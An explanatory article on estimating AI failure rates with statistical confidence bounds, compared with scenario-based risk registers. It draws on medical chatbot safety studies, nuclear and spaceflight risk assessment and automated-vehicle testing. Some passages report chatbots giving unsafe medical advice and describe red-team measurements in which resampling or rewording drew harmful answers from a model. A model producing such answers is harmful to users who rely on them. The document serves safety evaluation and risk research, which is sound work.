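# Statistical bounds on failure rates as an alternative to listing scenarios in AI risk assessment

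## What does it mean to bound a failure rate instead of listing the ways of failing?

An AI system fails when it does something it must not do, such as recommending a harmful remedy or deleting files that its user needed. Risk assessment means estimating, before and during use, how likely such failures are and how much damage they would do. The traditional method starts with a scenario list, or risk register, which sets out the ways harm could arise, usually with a likelihood, a severity and a countermeasure for each. Another method, familiar from factory quality control and drug trials, is to sample the system's behaviour, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated level of confidence. Testers using this method do not have to foresee how the system will fail, but they must be able to recognise a failure when they see one.

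### Two assessments of a medical chatbot

One example is a public chatbot that must not give dangerous medical advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) 222 questions of the kind that patients type into a search engine. Physicians marked each answer as acceptable or problematic without knowing which chatbot had written it. They tagged an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

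One table in the paper comes close to a scenario list. It pairs excerpts from the answers with the physician's objection and the worst outcome that could follow. GPT-4o suggested water for a constipated baby, which can kill a young infant. Llama suggested tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can damage the eye. Asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o did not check whether the object was actually a button battery. If each row also had a likelihood and a countermeasure, the table would be a risk register. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) uses typical scales for such ratings. Its reviewers graded safety concerns in Kenyan clinicians' notes by likelihood of harm, from none to guaranteed, and by severity, from mild to life-threatening.

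A developer can act on a row like the one about water, but not on a failure that nobody has listed. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, because it penalises only the unsafe statements that clinicians recorded in advance for each question, while there are "essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice".

In the same set of answers, physicians tagged 5.0% of Claude's as unsafe (11 of 222) and 13.5% of GPT-4o's (30 of 222). If the questions were independent random draws, a standard calculation would put the upper bound on Claude's rate of unsafe answers at about 8%, with 95% confidence. That bound covers every kind of mistake the physicians would recognise, including unsafe advice about water for infants and kinds no one had thought of before the test, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix.

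### The parts of a failure-rate claim

The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution, produces a stated kind of failure. If the trial, the distribution or the kind of failure is left unspecified, p doesn't refer to anything definite. For Claude, the full result would be roughly that, with 95% confidence, the system gives an unsafe answer to at most 8% of single questions from a stated source. One licensed physician decides which answers are unsafe, and the evidence is 11 unsafe answers in 222.

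Bounding a failure rate starts with defining the failure event, because changing the definition can change the count. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* tested five chatbots on recurrent mouth ulcers. Reviewers coded 16 of 150 answers as potentially unsafe, or 11 when minor cases were left out. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, on nerve pain in diabetes, 28 of 300 answers were unsafe or potentially so, but only 6 of those were major. The failure rate in that study is 9.3% if all 28 answers count as failures and 2% if only the major ones do.

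A failure rate also depends on the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Reviewers in the Kenyan study classed 37 pieces of AI advice as major safety concerns. A single reviewer contributed 10 of them, and a later audit by Agweyu and colleagues found that many of the 37 were judgement calls. Automated judges also need a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or more. With a cut-off of 0.5, the paper's rates of harmful answers would have been the same or higher.

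The trial is the unit that testers count, which may be a prompt, an output, an agent's run, a red-team campaign or an hour of operation. It is the part that reports most easily leave vague, and the choice of trial can greatly change the measured failure rate. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When a trial was one answer to a request, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When a trial was 10,000 sampled answers to a request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

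Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found the same ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. According to the card, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the card.

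A rate also needs a distribution, meaning how often each input turns up. Inputs come from the test distribution during testing and from the deployment distribution in real use. Draelos and colleagues picked 91 of their questions by hand from a Google dataset of common searches and generated 131 more on children's and women's health. This sensible test set is not a random sample of what patients ask, so the 8% bound strictly holds only for hypothetical questions chosen the same way. The Kenyan reviewers could better estimate the rate in real use because they worked from an age-stratified random sample of real consultations in which clinicians at 16 clinics had asked GPT-4o for a full consultation. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 responses, or 7.8%, with a 95% interval of 6.5% to 9.3%. That figure applies only to those clinics in the third quarter of 2024. As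 Kaur points out, a test with no failures on one distribution puts no limit on the rate under another unless a further assumption links the two.

A bound on a failure rate depends on the number of trials, n, the number of failures, k, and the confidence level. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact values of both n and k for a harm rate. If a disclosure says only "We observed no harmful outputs", the upper bound at 95% confidence could be 0.57% if the testers ran 520 prompts or 0.14% if they ran 2,100. At 99% confidence, the bound for 520 prompts rises to 0.88%.

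The claim should also specify which system was tested. Meta's public website switched from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1 while Draelos and colleagues were collecting answers, so their figure for "Llama" combines 15 answers from one model with 207 from the other.

### Four numbers that people confuse

The 5.0% for Claude is a point estimate, a single best value for the failure rate. It comes with no guarantee that the true rate isn't higher. When a test finds no failures, the usual point estimate is zero, which is almost never a believable failure rate for a chatbot.

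The 8% is an upper confidence bound, and its guarantee applies to the procedure that produced it. If many teams each drew a fresh sample of 222 questions and ran the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get a value at or above the true rate. Statisticians call bounds and estimates calibrated when they are right as often as stated. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below 8%, although readers nearly always interpret it that way.

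That statement would be a Bayesian probability, which also depends on a prior, meaning what one believed about the rate before the test. Kaur compares two candidate rates, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts without a failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would then give the higher rate a probability of 44%, while someone who started at 90% would give it 87%. The upper confidence bound is 0.57% for both, well above either candidate. A regulator who asks "how likely is it that this system is safe enough?" is asking for a Bayesian probability, and has to accept that the prior will be open to argument.

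The probability of harm in the world differs from the failure rate. In the Kenyan study, the failure rate was 7.8%, and clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part, but follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm. If those 67 cases are treated as independent trials, the result still allows an injury rate of up to about 4% per adopted recommendation at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes the reviews would have caught every injury. The patients also had a clinician between them and the model, whereas users of a public chatbot have nobody. Draelos and colleagues add that when a patient suffers a catastrophe, hardly anyone will think to search the chat history for the cause.

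### Why the rate exists although nobody can cover the inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more meaningful ones than a team could try. An agent, a model that acts through software tools, also reads web pages, files and error messages that other people write and change, and each of its actions alters what it reads next.

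Similar inputs can differ in failure rate by a factor of a million or more, so testing a few hundred representative questions may reveal little about the rest. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without any attempt at trickery. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" about once in eight million samples. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the estimate was 28%.

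None of this makes the failure rate undefined. As Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a language model assigns a definite probability to every possible completion of a prompt: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Add up the probabilities of all completions that the judge would flag and the sum is the chance of failure on that prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of the query. The failure rate for single outputs is then its average over the distribution D from which the queries x come:

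p = E<sub>x∼D</sub>[p<sub>elicit</sub>(x)]

Anyone who can sample from D can estimate p, even though nobody can write out the sum or the average. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of samples and on p, not on how many prompts exist. For the same reason, a pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. For an agent or a long conversation, D has to describe how users and surroundings respond at each step, so it is much harder to specify.

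The drawback is that an average failure rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across queries. A rate of one in a million may mean that every query fails once in a million samples, or that one query in a million fails every time. In either case, a small sample will almost certainly contain no failures.

### What volume does to a small rate

Suppose that p is one in a million and that the system produces a billion outputs a day. The expected number of failures is N × p, or 1,000 a day. This holds whether or not the trials are independent. The chance of at least one failure does depend on independence; given that, it is

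1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

because (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> is the chance that all N trials go well. Jones and colleagues use a more general form for a set of queries with different elicitation probabilities: 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − p<sub>i</sub>).

| Independent trials (N) at p = one in a million | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
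| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The two right-hand columns agree while N × p is small, then diverge as it grows. Angell and colleagues treat them as the same in a footnote, where they approximate the chance of at least one failure in a million queries as N × p = 1. The average is one failure, but more than a third of days with that many queries would have none.

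United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that over 5% of messages concern health care. Together, these figures imply something like 125 million health messages a day. Multiplying this by the 13.5% that physicians found for GPT-4o in 2024 would be wrong, because the messages include questions about bills and insurance, and the model has changed.

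The acceptable failure rate, δ, is the highest rate that a responsible authority has declared tolerable for a stated use. If an authority tolerated one dangerous answer a day across 125 million messages, δ would be eight in a billion. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A test of 520 prompts with no failures supports an upper bound of 0.57%. A system answering 125 million messages a day could stay within that bound and still give about 700,000 dangerous answers daily.

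## Why can a list of scenarios not be finished, and what is it still good for?

Nuclear engineers faced the same shortage of trials half a century ago. They had to show that severe accidents would be extremely rare, but they could not run enough reactors for long enough to measure the rate directly. So they estimated the rate from lists of scenarios, and some researchers now apply the same method to AI.

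### From a list to a measure of risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote down the definition behind the method. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario gets a row with three entries, which they call a triplet: the scenario s, its likelihood p and the damage x. The risk is the complete set of rows:

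R = {(s<sub>i</sub>, p<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Each row stands for a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or analysts will count the same event twice.

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. They prefer to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the likelihoods, starting from the worst, to produce a curve that gives the probability of at least each level of damage. A single rate for "release of radiation" would lump together outcomes of very different severity. In their example of a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, the probability that at least one person receives a dose of one millirem or more is about 12 in a million, while the probability that at least 1,000 people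 receive a million millirem, a fatal dose, is about 4 in a billion.

The nuclear industry calls the method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) describe it for the US nuclear regulator in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. Analysts draw diagrams of how an initial event, such as a loss of grid power, could combine with equipment failures and operator errors to damage the reactor core. They then estimate how often each basic event happens and combine the estimates.

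Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, both will fail one time in 2,500, and the plant will be left without any power once in 25,000 years. Maintenance records show how often generators fail to start, so analysts can calculate this figure without observing a plant for 25,000 years.

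### What missing scenarios do to the total

Now suppose that a flood could cut the outside power and drown both generators at once. Such a flood comes once in 1,000 years on average, and nobody put it on the list. The plant will lose all power about once in 960 years, 26 times as often as the analysts calculated, although their arithmetic was correct.

If the listed scenarios don't overlap and their likelihoods are right, the sum of the likelihoods is a lower bound on the total risk, because any missing scenario can only add to it. But someone deciding whether a plant is safe enough needs an upper bound.

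Critics raised this problem against the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US assessment of nuclear plants. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis can cover only a finite number, so they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the method has this limit, but they did not think it was a reason to build no reactors, because the analysis of any alternative would be just as incomplete.

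The regulator calls this problem completeness uncertainty, and Drouin and colleagues divide it into known and unknown gaps. A known gap might be that a plant has no earthquake analysis, or that its analysts left out ageing equipment because nobody agrees on how to model it. Analysts can often cover a known gap with a deliberately pessimistic estimate. They cannot do this for unknown gaps, so the guidance relies on other protections for those, such as safety margins.

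*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) uses past accidents to estimate how large such a margin should be. For the Space Shuttle, it uses a late risk model that included the lessons of both fatal accidents. When applied to the first flight, the model put the risk of losing the crew at about 1 in 12, while earlier forecasts had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what engineers had learned only from the accidents, to estimate the risk that a detailed assessment could have found at the time. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the actual risk was about five times that estimate.

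Benjamin and colleagues made a similar comparison for reactors. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Reactors worldwide have had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. They attribute only one of the three, Fukushima, to a kind of risk that the study had covered. Three accidents are weak evidence, though, and even if the prediction had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more melts in that time. The prediction was also for American plants, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

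The ratio of total risk to known risk varies between rockets. It was about five for the Shuttle, about ten for early launches of the Soviet Soyuz family, which was built in a hurry, and about three for the American Atlas. For Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, it was close to one. Engineers therefore seem to miss the most risk when a technology is new. Language models have no comparable record from which to choose a factor.

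### Lists of AI risks

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps that general standards prescribe for managing risk. After fixing the scope and criteria, an organisation identifies sources of risk, the events that could follow, the existing controls and the consequences. It then estimates likelihood and severity, decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, reduces it. An AI developer following these steps writes its scenario list at the identification stage, and a danger missing from the list goes through none of the later steps. Ziosi and colleagues find that the established techniques have so far had limited use on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). They mention Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) and Campos and colleagues (2025) among the few who have adapted methods from nuclear power and aviation.

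*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* describes a version of probabilistic risk assessment made for AI. Assessors start from a taxonomy of hazards and work through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what it can do in its surroundings and the parts of society it could affect. For each path to harm, they write down their assumptions, their reasoning and a likelihood. The framework has three listed weaknesses: assessors may miss unforeseen risks, their probabilities are subjective where there is no precedent, and the ready-made categories may narrow their thinking even though they are meant to widen the search.

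AI assessors also lack the data that nuclear risk assessment relies on. An analyst at a power plant can look up how often a pump or a generator fails, but a language model has no such parts. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that engineers don't have strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in any particular instance, so experts have to estimate most of the numbers.

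Other researchers collect scenarios without attaching likelihoods. The largest effort of this kind among those discussed here is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) present in *The AI risk repository*. It holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The researchers sort them by cause (a human or an AI, on purpose or not, before or after deployment) and by seven areas of effect, such as privacy, misinformation and weapons development. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives rounded figures for its growth:

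| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added | Risks per added framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

(Because of rounding, the additions sum to slightly more than the current total.) The last column is not falling towards zero, as it would be if the catalogue were close to complete and the researchers counted only new risks. Some of the growth is probably repetition, however. Slattery and colleagues say that people often use different words for the same concern.

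When the repository first came out, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework left out about 30% of the risks found across all the frameworks. That figure covers only risks that at least one framework had identified, so it excludes any that all of them missed.

A list can also be too short because its writers have one type of danger in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit on these grounds. They read the commitments as focusing on malicious users of very powerful future systems. They would add harms that require no malice, such as unemployment caused by systems that are just good enough to replace workers, or worse work from systems that are not good enough.

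### The same dispute over automated vehicles

Developers of automated vehicles have argued about sampling and listing for years. In mile-based testing, engineers let the vehicle drive, count crashes or near misses and calculate a rate. Serious crashes are so rare that a convincing result would take millions or billions of miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry largely resists this approach because it is expensive and dangerous. Companies favour scenario-based testing, in which engineers stage risky situations, such as a car cutting in at close range, in a simulator or on a test track.

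Zhao and colleagues argue that relying on scenarios brings back the questions that test miles were meant to answer. Engineers can vary speed, distance, weather and much else, so the combinations never run out and testing has no obvious stopping point. They may reach 100% on some coverage measure and still not know the probability of a crash, since coverage only describes which situations they have tried.

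Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. In a study of large IBM software systems that Zhao and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Repairing a hundred of these may improve safety less than repairing one common fault.

A rate for the whole of driving needs one more ingredient, which is how often each type of scenario comes up on the road. If the types cover all driving without overlapping, then

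p = w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>N</sub>f<sub>N</sub>

where f<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate within type i and w<sub>i</sub> is that type's share of real driving. The trial here is one driving situation. With this formula a scenario list becomes a way of organising a sample. The completeness problem remains, because a type that nobody listed has no term in the sum.

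Zhao and colleagues also model which method is better at finding a fault, and they conclude that neither always wins. Suppose a fault shows up in one of every 10,000 real driving situations, and all of these belong to one of ten scenario types. The team can afford 1,000 tests. If it samples situations as they occur on the road, it has a 9.5% chance of finding the fault. If it gives 100 tests to each type, the result depends on how common the dangerous type is:

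- If the type makes up 0.1% of real driving, the fault appears in one in ten of its cases, and 100 tests will almost certainly expose it.
- If the type makes up half of real driving, the fault appears in only one in 5,000 of its cases, and 100 tests have a 2% chance of exposing it.

Scenario testing is useful when engineers correctly guess that an uncommon situation is dangerous, but they don't know beforehand whether their guess is right.

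Simulation adds its own error. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They propose that engineers accept a simulator only if its estimate is within a set distance of the road estimate at a set confidence level. With a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, this simulator would fail. More simulated runs reduce the random error, but if the simulator is biased, engineers have to rebuild it because more runs won't correct the bias.

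### Estimating what is not on the list

Kaplan and Garrick answered their critics by adding a single row, "other", to cover all the scenarios nobody had thought of. This makes the list logically complete, and the dispute is then about what likelihood to assign to that row. They proposed using Bayes' theorem to update a prior on the fact that no such scenario has occurred so far. If unlisted accidents happen φ times a year on average, the chance of seeing none in T years is e<sup>−φT</sup>. Over 1,000 reactor-years, that chance is 37% if the rate is one per 1,000 reactor-years and 90% if it is one per 10,000. The absence of such accidents therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 2.5.

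The empty record of the "other" row is weaker evidence than it looks. When an unlisted scenario occurs, analysts add it to the list, as Kaplan and Garrick note, so the "other" row always stays empty. If every accident in an industry were of a new kind, the row would still be empty after a hundred accidents, even though the next accident would almost certainly be of a new kind too.

It makes more sense to count how often past incidents were surprises. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does this with very little data. Take n incidents, sort them by type and count the types that occur exactly once. Call that number f<sub>1</sub>. The probability that the next incident is of a type not yet seen is approximately

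f<sub>1</sub> / n

Suppose a company has records of 10,000 incidents, and 30 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30 / 10,000, or 0.3%. This works because each of those 30 incidents, and none of the others, would have been of a new type if it had come last. If the incidents are independent draws from one distribution, any of them could equally well have come last, so the share that would have been new is a fair estimate for the next draw.

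Let π<sub>i</sub> be the probability that an incident is of type i. The expected value of f<sub>1</sub> / n is the sum over all types of π<sub>i</sub>(1 − π<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>, which is exactly the probability that an incident belongs to a type absent from n − 1 earlier ones. Calculating the estimate doesn't require knowing how many types exist. In the imaginary industry where every accident is new, f<sub>1</sub> equals n, so the estimate is 100%, as it should be.

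The 0.3% is a probability per incident, so if one session in 1,000 leads to an incident, about three sessions in a million lead to one of a new type. It is also a point estimate, and chance could easily have produced 20 or 40 types seen once instead of 30. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts incidents into types. With very broad types, hardly any would occur only once, and the estimate would be close to zero. If two clerks file the same fault under different names, one type seen twice becomes two types seen once, and the estimate goes up.

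Software testers already use the idea. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Marcel Böhme and colleagues treat this as a search for species, where a species may be a part of the code that an input reaches. The number of species that only one input has reached, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will reach something new. Testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop. But many fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs, and Böhme and colleagues found that the usual estimates are then too low, sometimes far too low.

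Records of AI incidents break the assumption in more serious ways. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tracks reported AI incidents, and reporting is selective. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity is more likely to be recorded than bad advice that nobody recognised as bad. A single flaw can also produce thousands of nearly identical incidents, which increases n without adding much information and lowers the estimate.

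Above all, the next incident may not come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Ten thousand incidents with a chatbot that only answers questions contain no information about the files that its successor, an agent with access to a computer, might delete. The 0.3% estimate would be valid only for the old system. It fails for the same reason when an attacker looks for types of failure the developer has not seen.

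### What testers still need lists for

Testers still need a list to define the failures they will count. In aircraft engineering, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, the definition comes from hazard analysis, the search for circumstances that could lead to harm. Engineers use the hazards to write safety requirements, which include acceptable failure rates. For instance, the most dangerous failures must not be expected even once in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Engineers then test whether the system meets these requirements.

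Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to that last step. They trace all failures to the requirements and the analysis behind them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, on which software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. Its developers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. More testing against the same requirements would not have added the missing hazard to them. A chatbot's developer can make the same mistake. If physicians judge answers only for medical accuracy, nobody will count it as a failure when the chatbot gives a suicidal user accurate information about lethal doses, and no number of sampled questions will reveal how often that happens.

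A list also helps testers account for severity. The 8% bound on Claude's rate of unsafe answers counts minor and fatal errors equally. Testers can calculate a separate bound for each kind, but only after going through the consequences case by case.

Scenario models can help engineers notice changes in risk that a count of failures would reveal far too slowly. Part-way through the Shuttle programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues report a reconstruction in which this change raised the risk of losing the crew by about 80%. Flights were few and losses rarer, so a count of losses could not have revealed the increase for years. An analyst whose list of scenarios included debris hitting the wing would at least have known what to inspect.

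Engineers also need to know the cause of a failure to fix it. Benjamin and colleagues found that the loss rates of the launch vehicles they studied typically fell by half in about 40 flights, which they attribute to engineers removing each unexpected cause as soon as it appeared. Counting losses showed that the rockets were getting safer, but engineers made them safer by learning why earlier ones had failed.

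Some events cannot be sampled. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* gives the example of safety measures that depend on central control of a model and stop working once an outsider gains access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. No set of prompts contains that event. An analyst can still ask who would want the weights, how they might get them and which safeguards would then stop working. A developer can use the answers to improve its security, even if the likelihood in the table is a guess.

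## What does a test with no failures prove?

For failures that testers can sample, the best possible result is a test with no failures. Suppose a chatbot answers 520 prompts and the judge finds nothing wrong. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 answers would get the same result more often than not. To interpret a clean result, testers have to work out how high the failure rate could be before that result would be surprising.

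### The rule of three

As before, n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 520 prompts, that probability is 59% if the failure rate is one in 1,000 and 0.5% if it is one in 100. A clean test therefore gives little reason to doubt the lower rate and a very good reason to doubt the higher one. The upper confidence bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean test has dropped to a chosen small value α, which is 5% for 95% confidence:

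(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = α, so p = 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup>

This formula produced the earlier bounds of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts and 0.14% for 2,100.

A test leads to a false claim that "the rate is at most 0.57%" only if the true rate is higher and the test still has no failures. If the true rate is 0.6%, this happens in 4.4% of tests, and at higher rates it happens less often. The chance that a test leads to a false claim therefore never exceeds 5%.

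Taking logarithms gives a formula simple enough to work out mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it because many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%. Eypasch applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with rates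 of up to 0.4% or up to 12%, which by the rule correspond to about 750 and 25 operations.

A high bound may only mean that the test was small. Suppose one chatbot has no failures in 100 prompts and another has ten in 1,000. The first has a bound of 3% and the second 1.7%, yet the first may well be safer. Adding bounds causes a different problem, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as compounded pessimism. If a judge checks the same 520 answers for ten kinds of failure and finds none, each kind has a bound of 0.57%. The ten bounds add up to 5.7%, but the bound on the rate of answers with any of the ten failures is still 0.57%, because none of the 520 answers had one.

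### When a few failures turn up

The same reasoning works if the judge finds k failures. The bound is then the rate at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability α. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two who published it in 1934. It is the value of p that solves

Σ<sub>i=0…k</sub> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup> = α

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, only the first term remains, and the formula is the zero-failure bound again. The 8% bound on Claude's unsafe medical answers, from 11 failures in 222, comes from this calculation.

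If a test of 520 prompts has two failures, the point estimate of the failure rate is 0.38%. At a true rate of 1.21%, a test of this size would have no failures 0.2% of the time, exactly one 1.2% of the time and exactly two 3.7% of the time. These add up to 5%, so the 95% upper bound is 1.21%. With one failure, it would have been 0.91%. For rare failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. After two failures, a developer who had hoped for a bound of 0.57% would need about 1,100 prompts in all, with no further failures.

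The interval taught in most introductory textbooks, which relies on the bell curve, is unsuitable when a test has no failures. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned clinicians not to use the common approximations for studies with no adverse events. The textbook formula adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed failure rate. Both are zero if nothing failed, so the upper limit would be zero too. For two failures in 520, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.83%, about a third too low.

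Developers usually repair a failure when they find one. The repair changes the system, so the count of failure-free trials has to start again. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A system with a true failure rate of 0.6% passes a 520-prompt test only 4.4% of the time, but a team that runs up to ten such tests on it and publishes the first clean one has a 36% chance of publishing a bound below the true rate.

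### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound describes which rates a test has made implausible. It doesn't measure how far the result should shift someone's belief between two particular rates. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security firm APIsec, tries to measure this in a preprint from July 2026. The method takes a worrying rate p<sub>u</sub> and an acceptable rate p<sub>s</sub>, and divides the chance of a clean test under the first by the chance under the second:

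likelihood ratio = [(1 − p<sub>u</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

A clean test multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by this ratio, which was 0.77 in the earlier comparison of one in 1,000 with one in 2,000. For one in 100 against one in 200, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.07, so the odds of the worrying rate fall by a factor of about 14.

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed. If the acceptable rate is r times the worrying one, and the odds have to fall by a factor F, then

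n ≈ ln(F) / [p<sub>u</sub>(1 − r)]

Kaur derives F from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts at even odds, needs a factor of 100.

The table gives Kaur's results for r = 0.5, comparing the stated failure rate with half that rate. The row on false certification, which refers to the chance that a system with the stated failure rate passes a test that allows no failures, does not depend on r.

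| Purpose of a clean test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the odds of the higher rate by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The false-certification row uses the rule of three in reverse, so the number of prompts is about 3 divided by the failure rate. Existing public test sets are large enough for the first column. A system that fails once in 100 prompts would complete AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure only 0.5% of the time. A system that fails once in 1,000 would do so 59% of the time. With the largest set that Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, that figure falls to 12%.

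Comparing two systems takes many more trials than bounding one system's failure rate. If one model fails once in 100 prompts and another fails half as often, testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Kaur also reports that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In a 520-prompt test comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time about three times. For rates well below one in 1,000, a single failure is the stronger evidence, as one would expect. It nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean test is almost no evidence.

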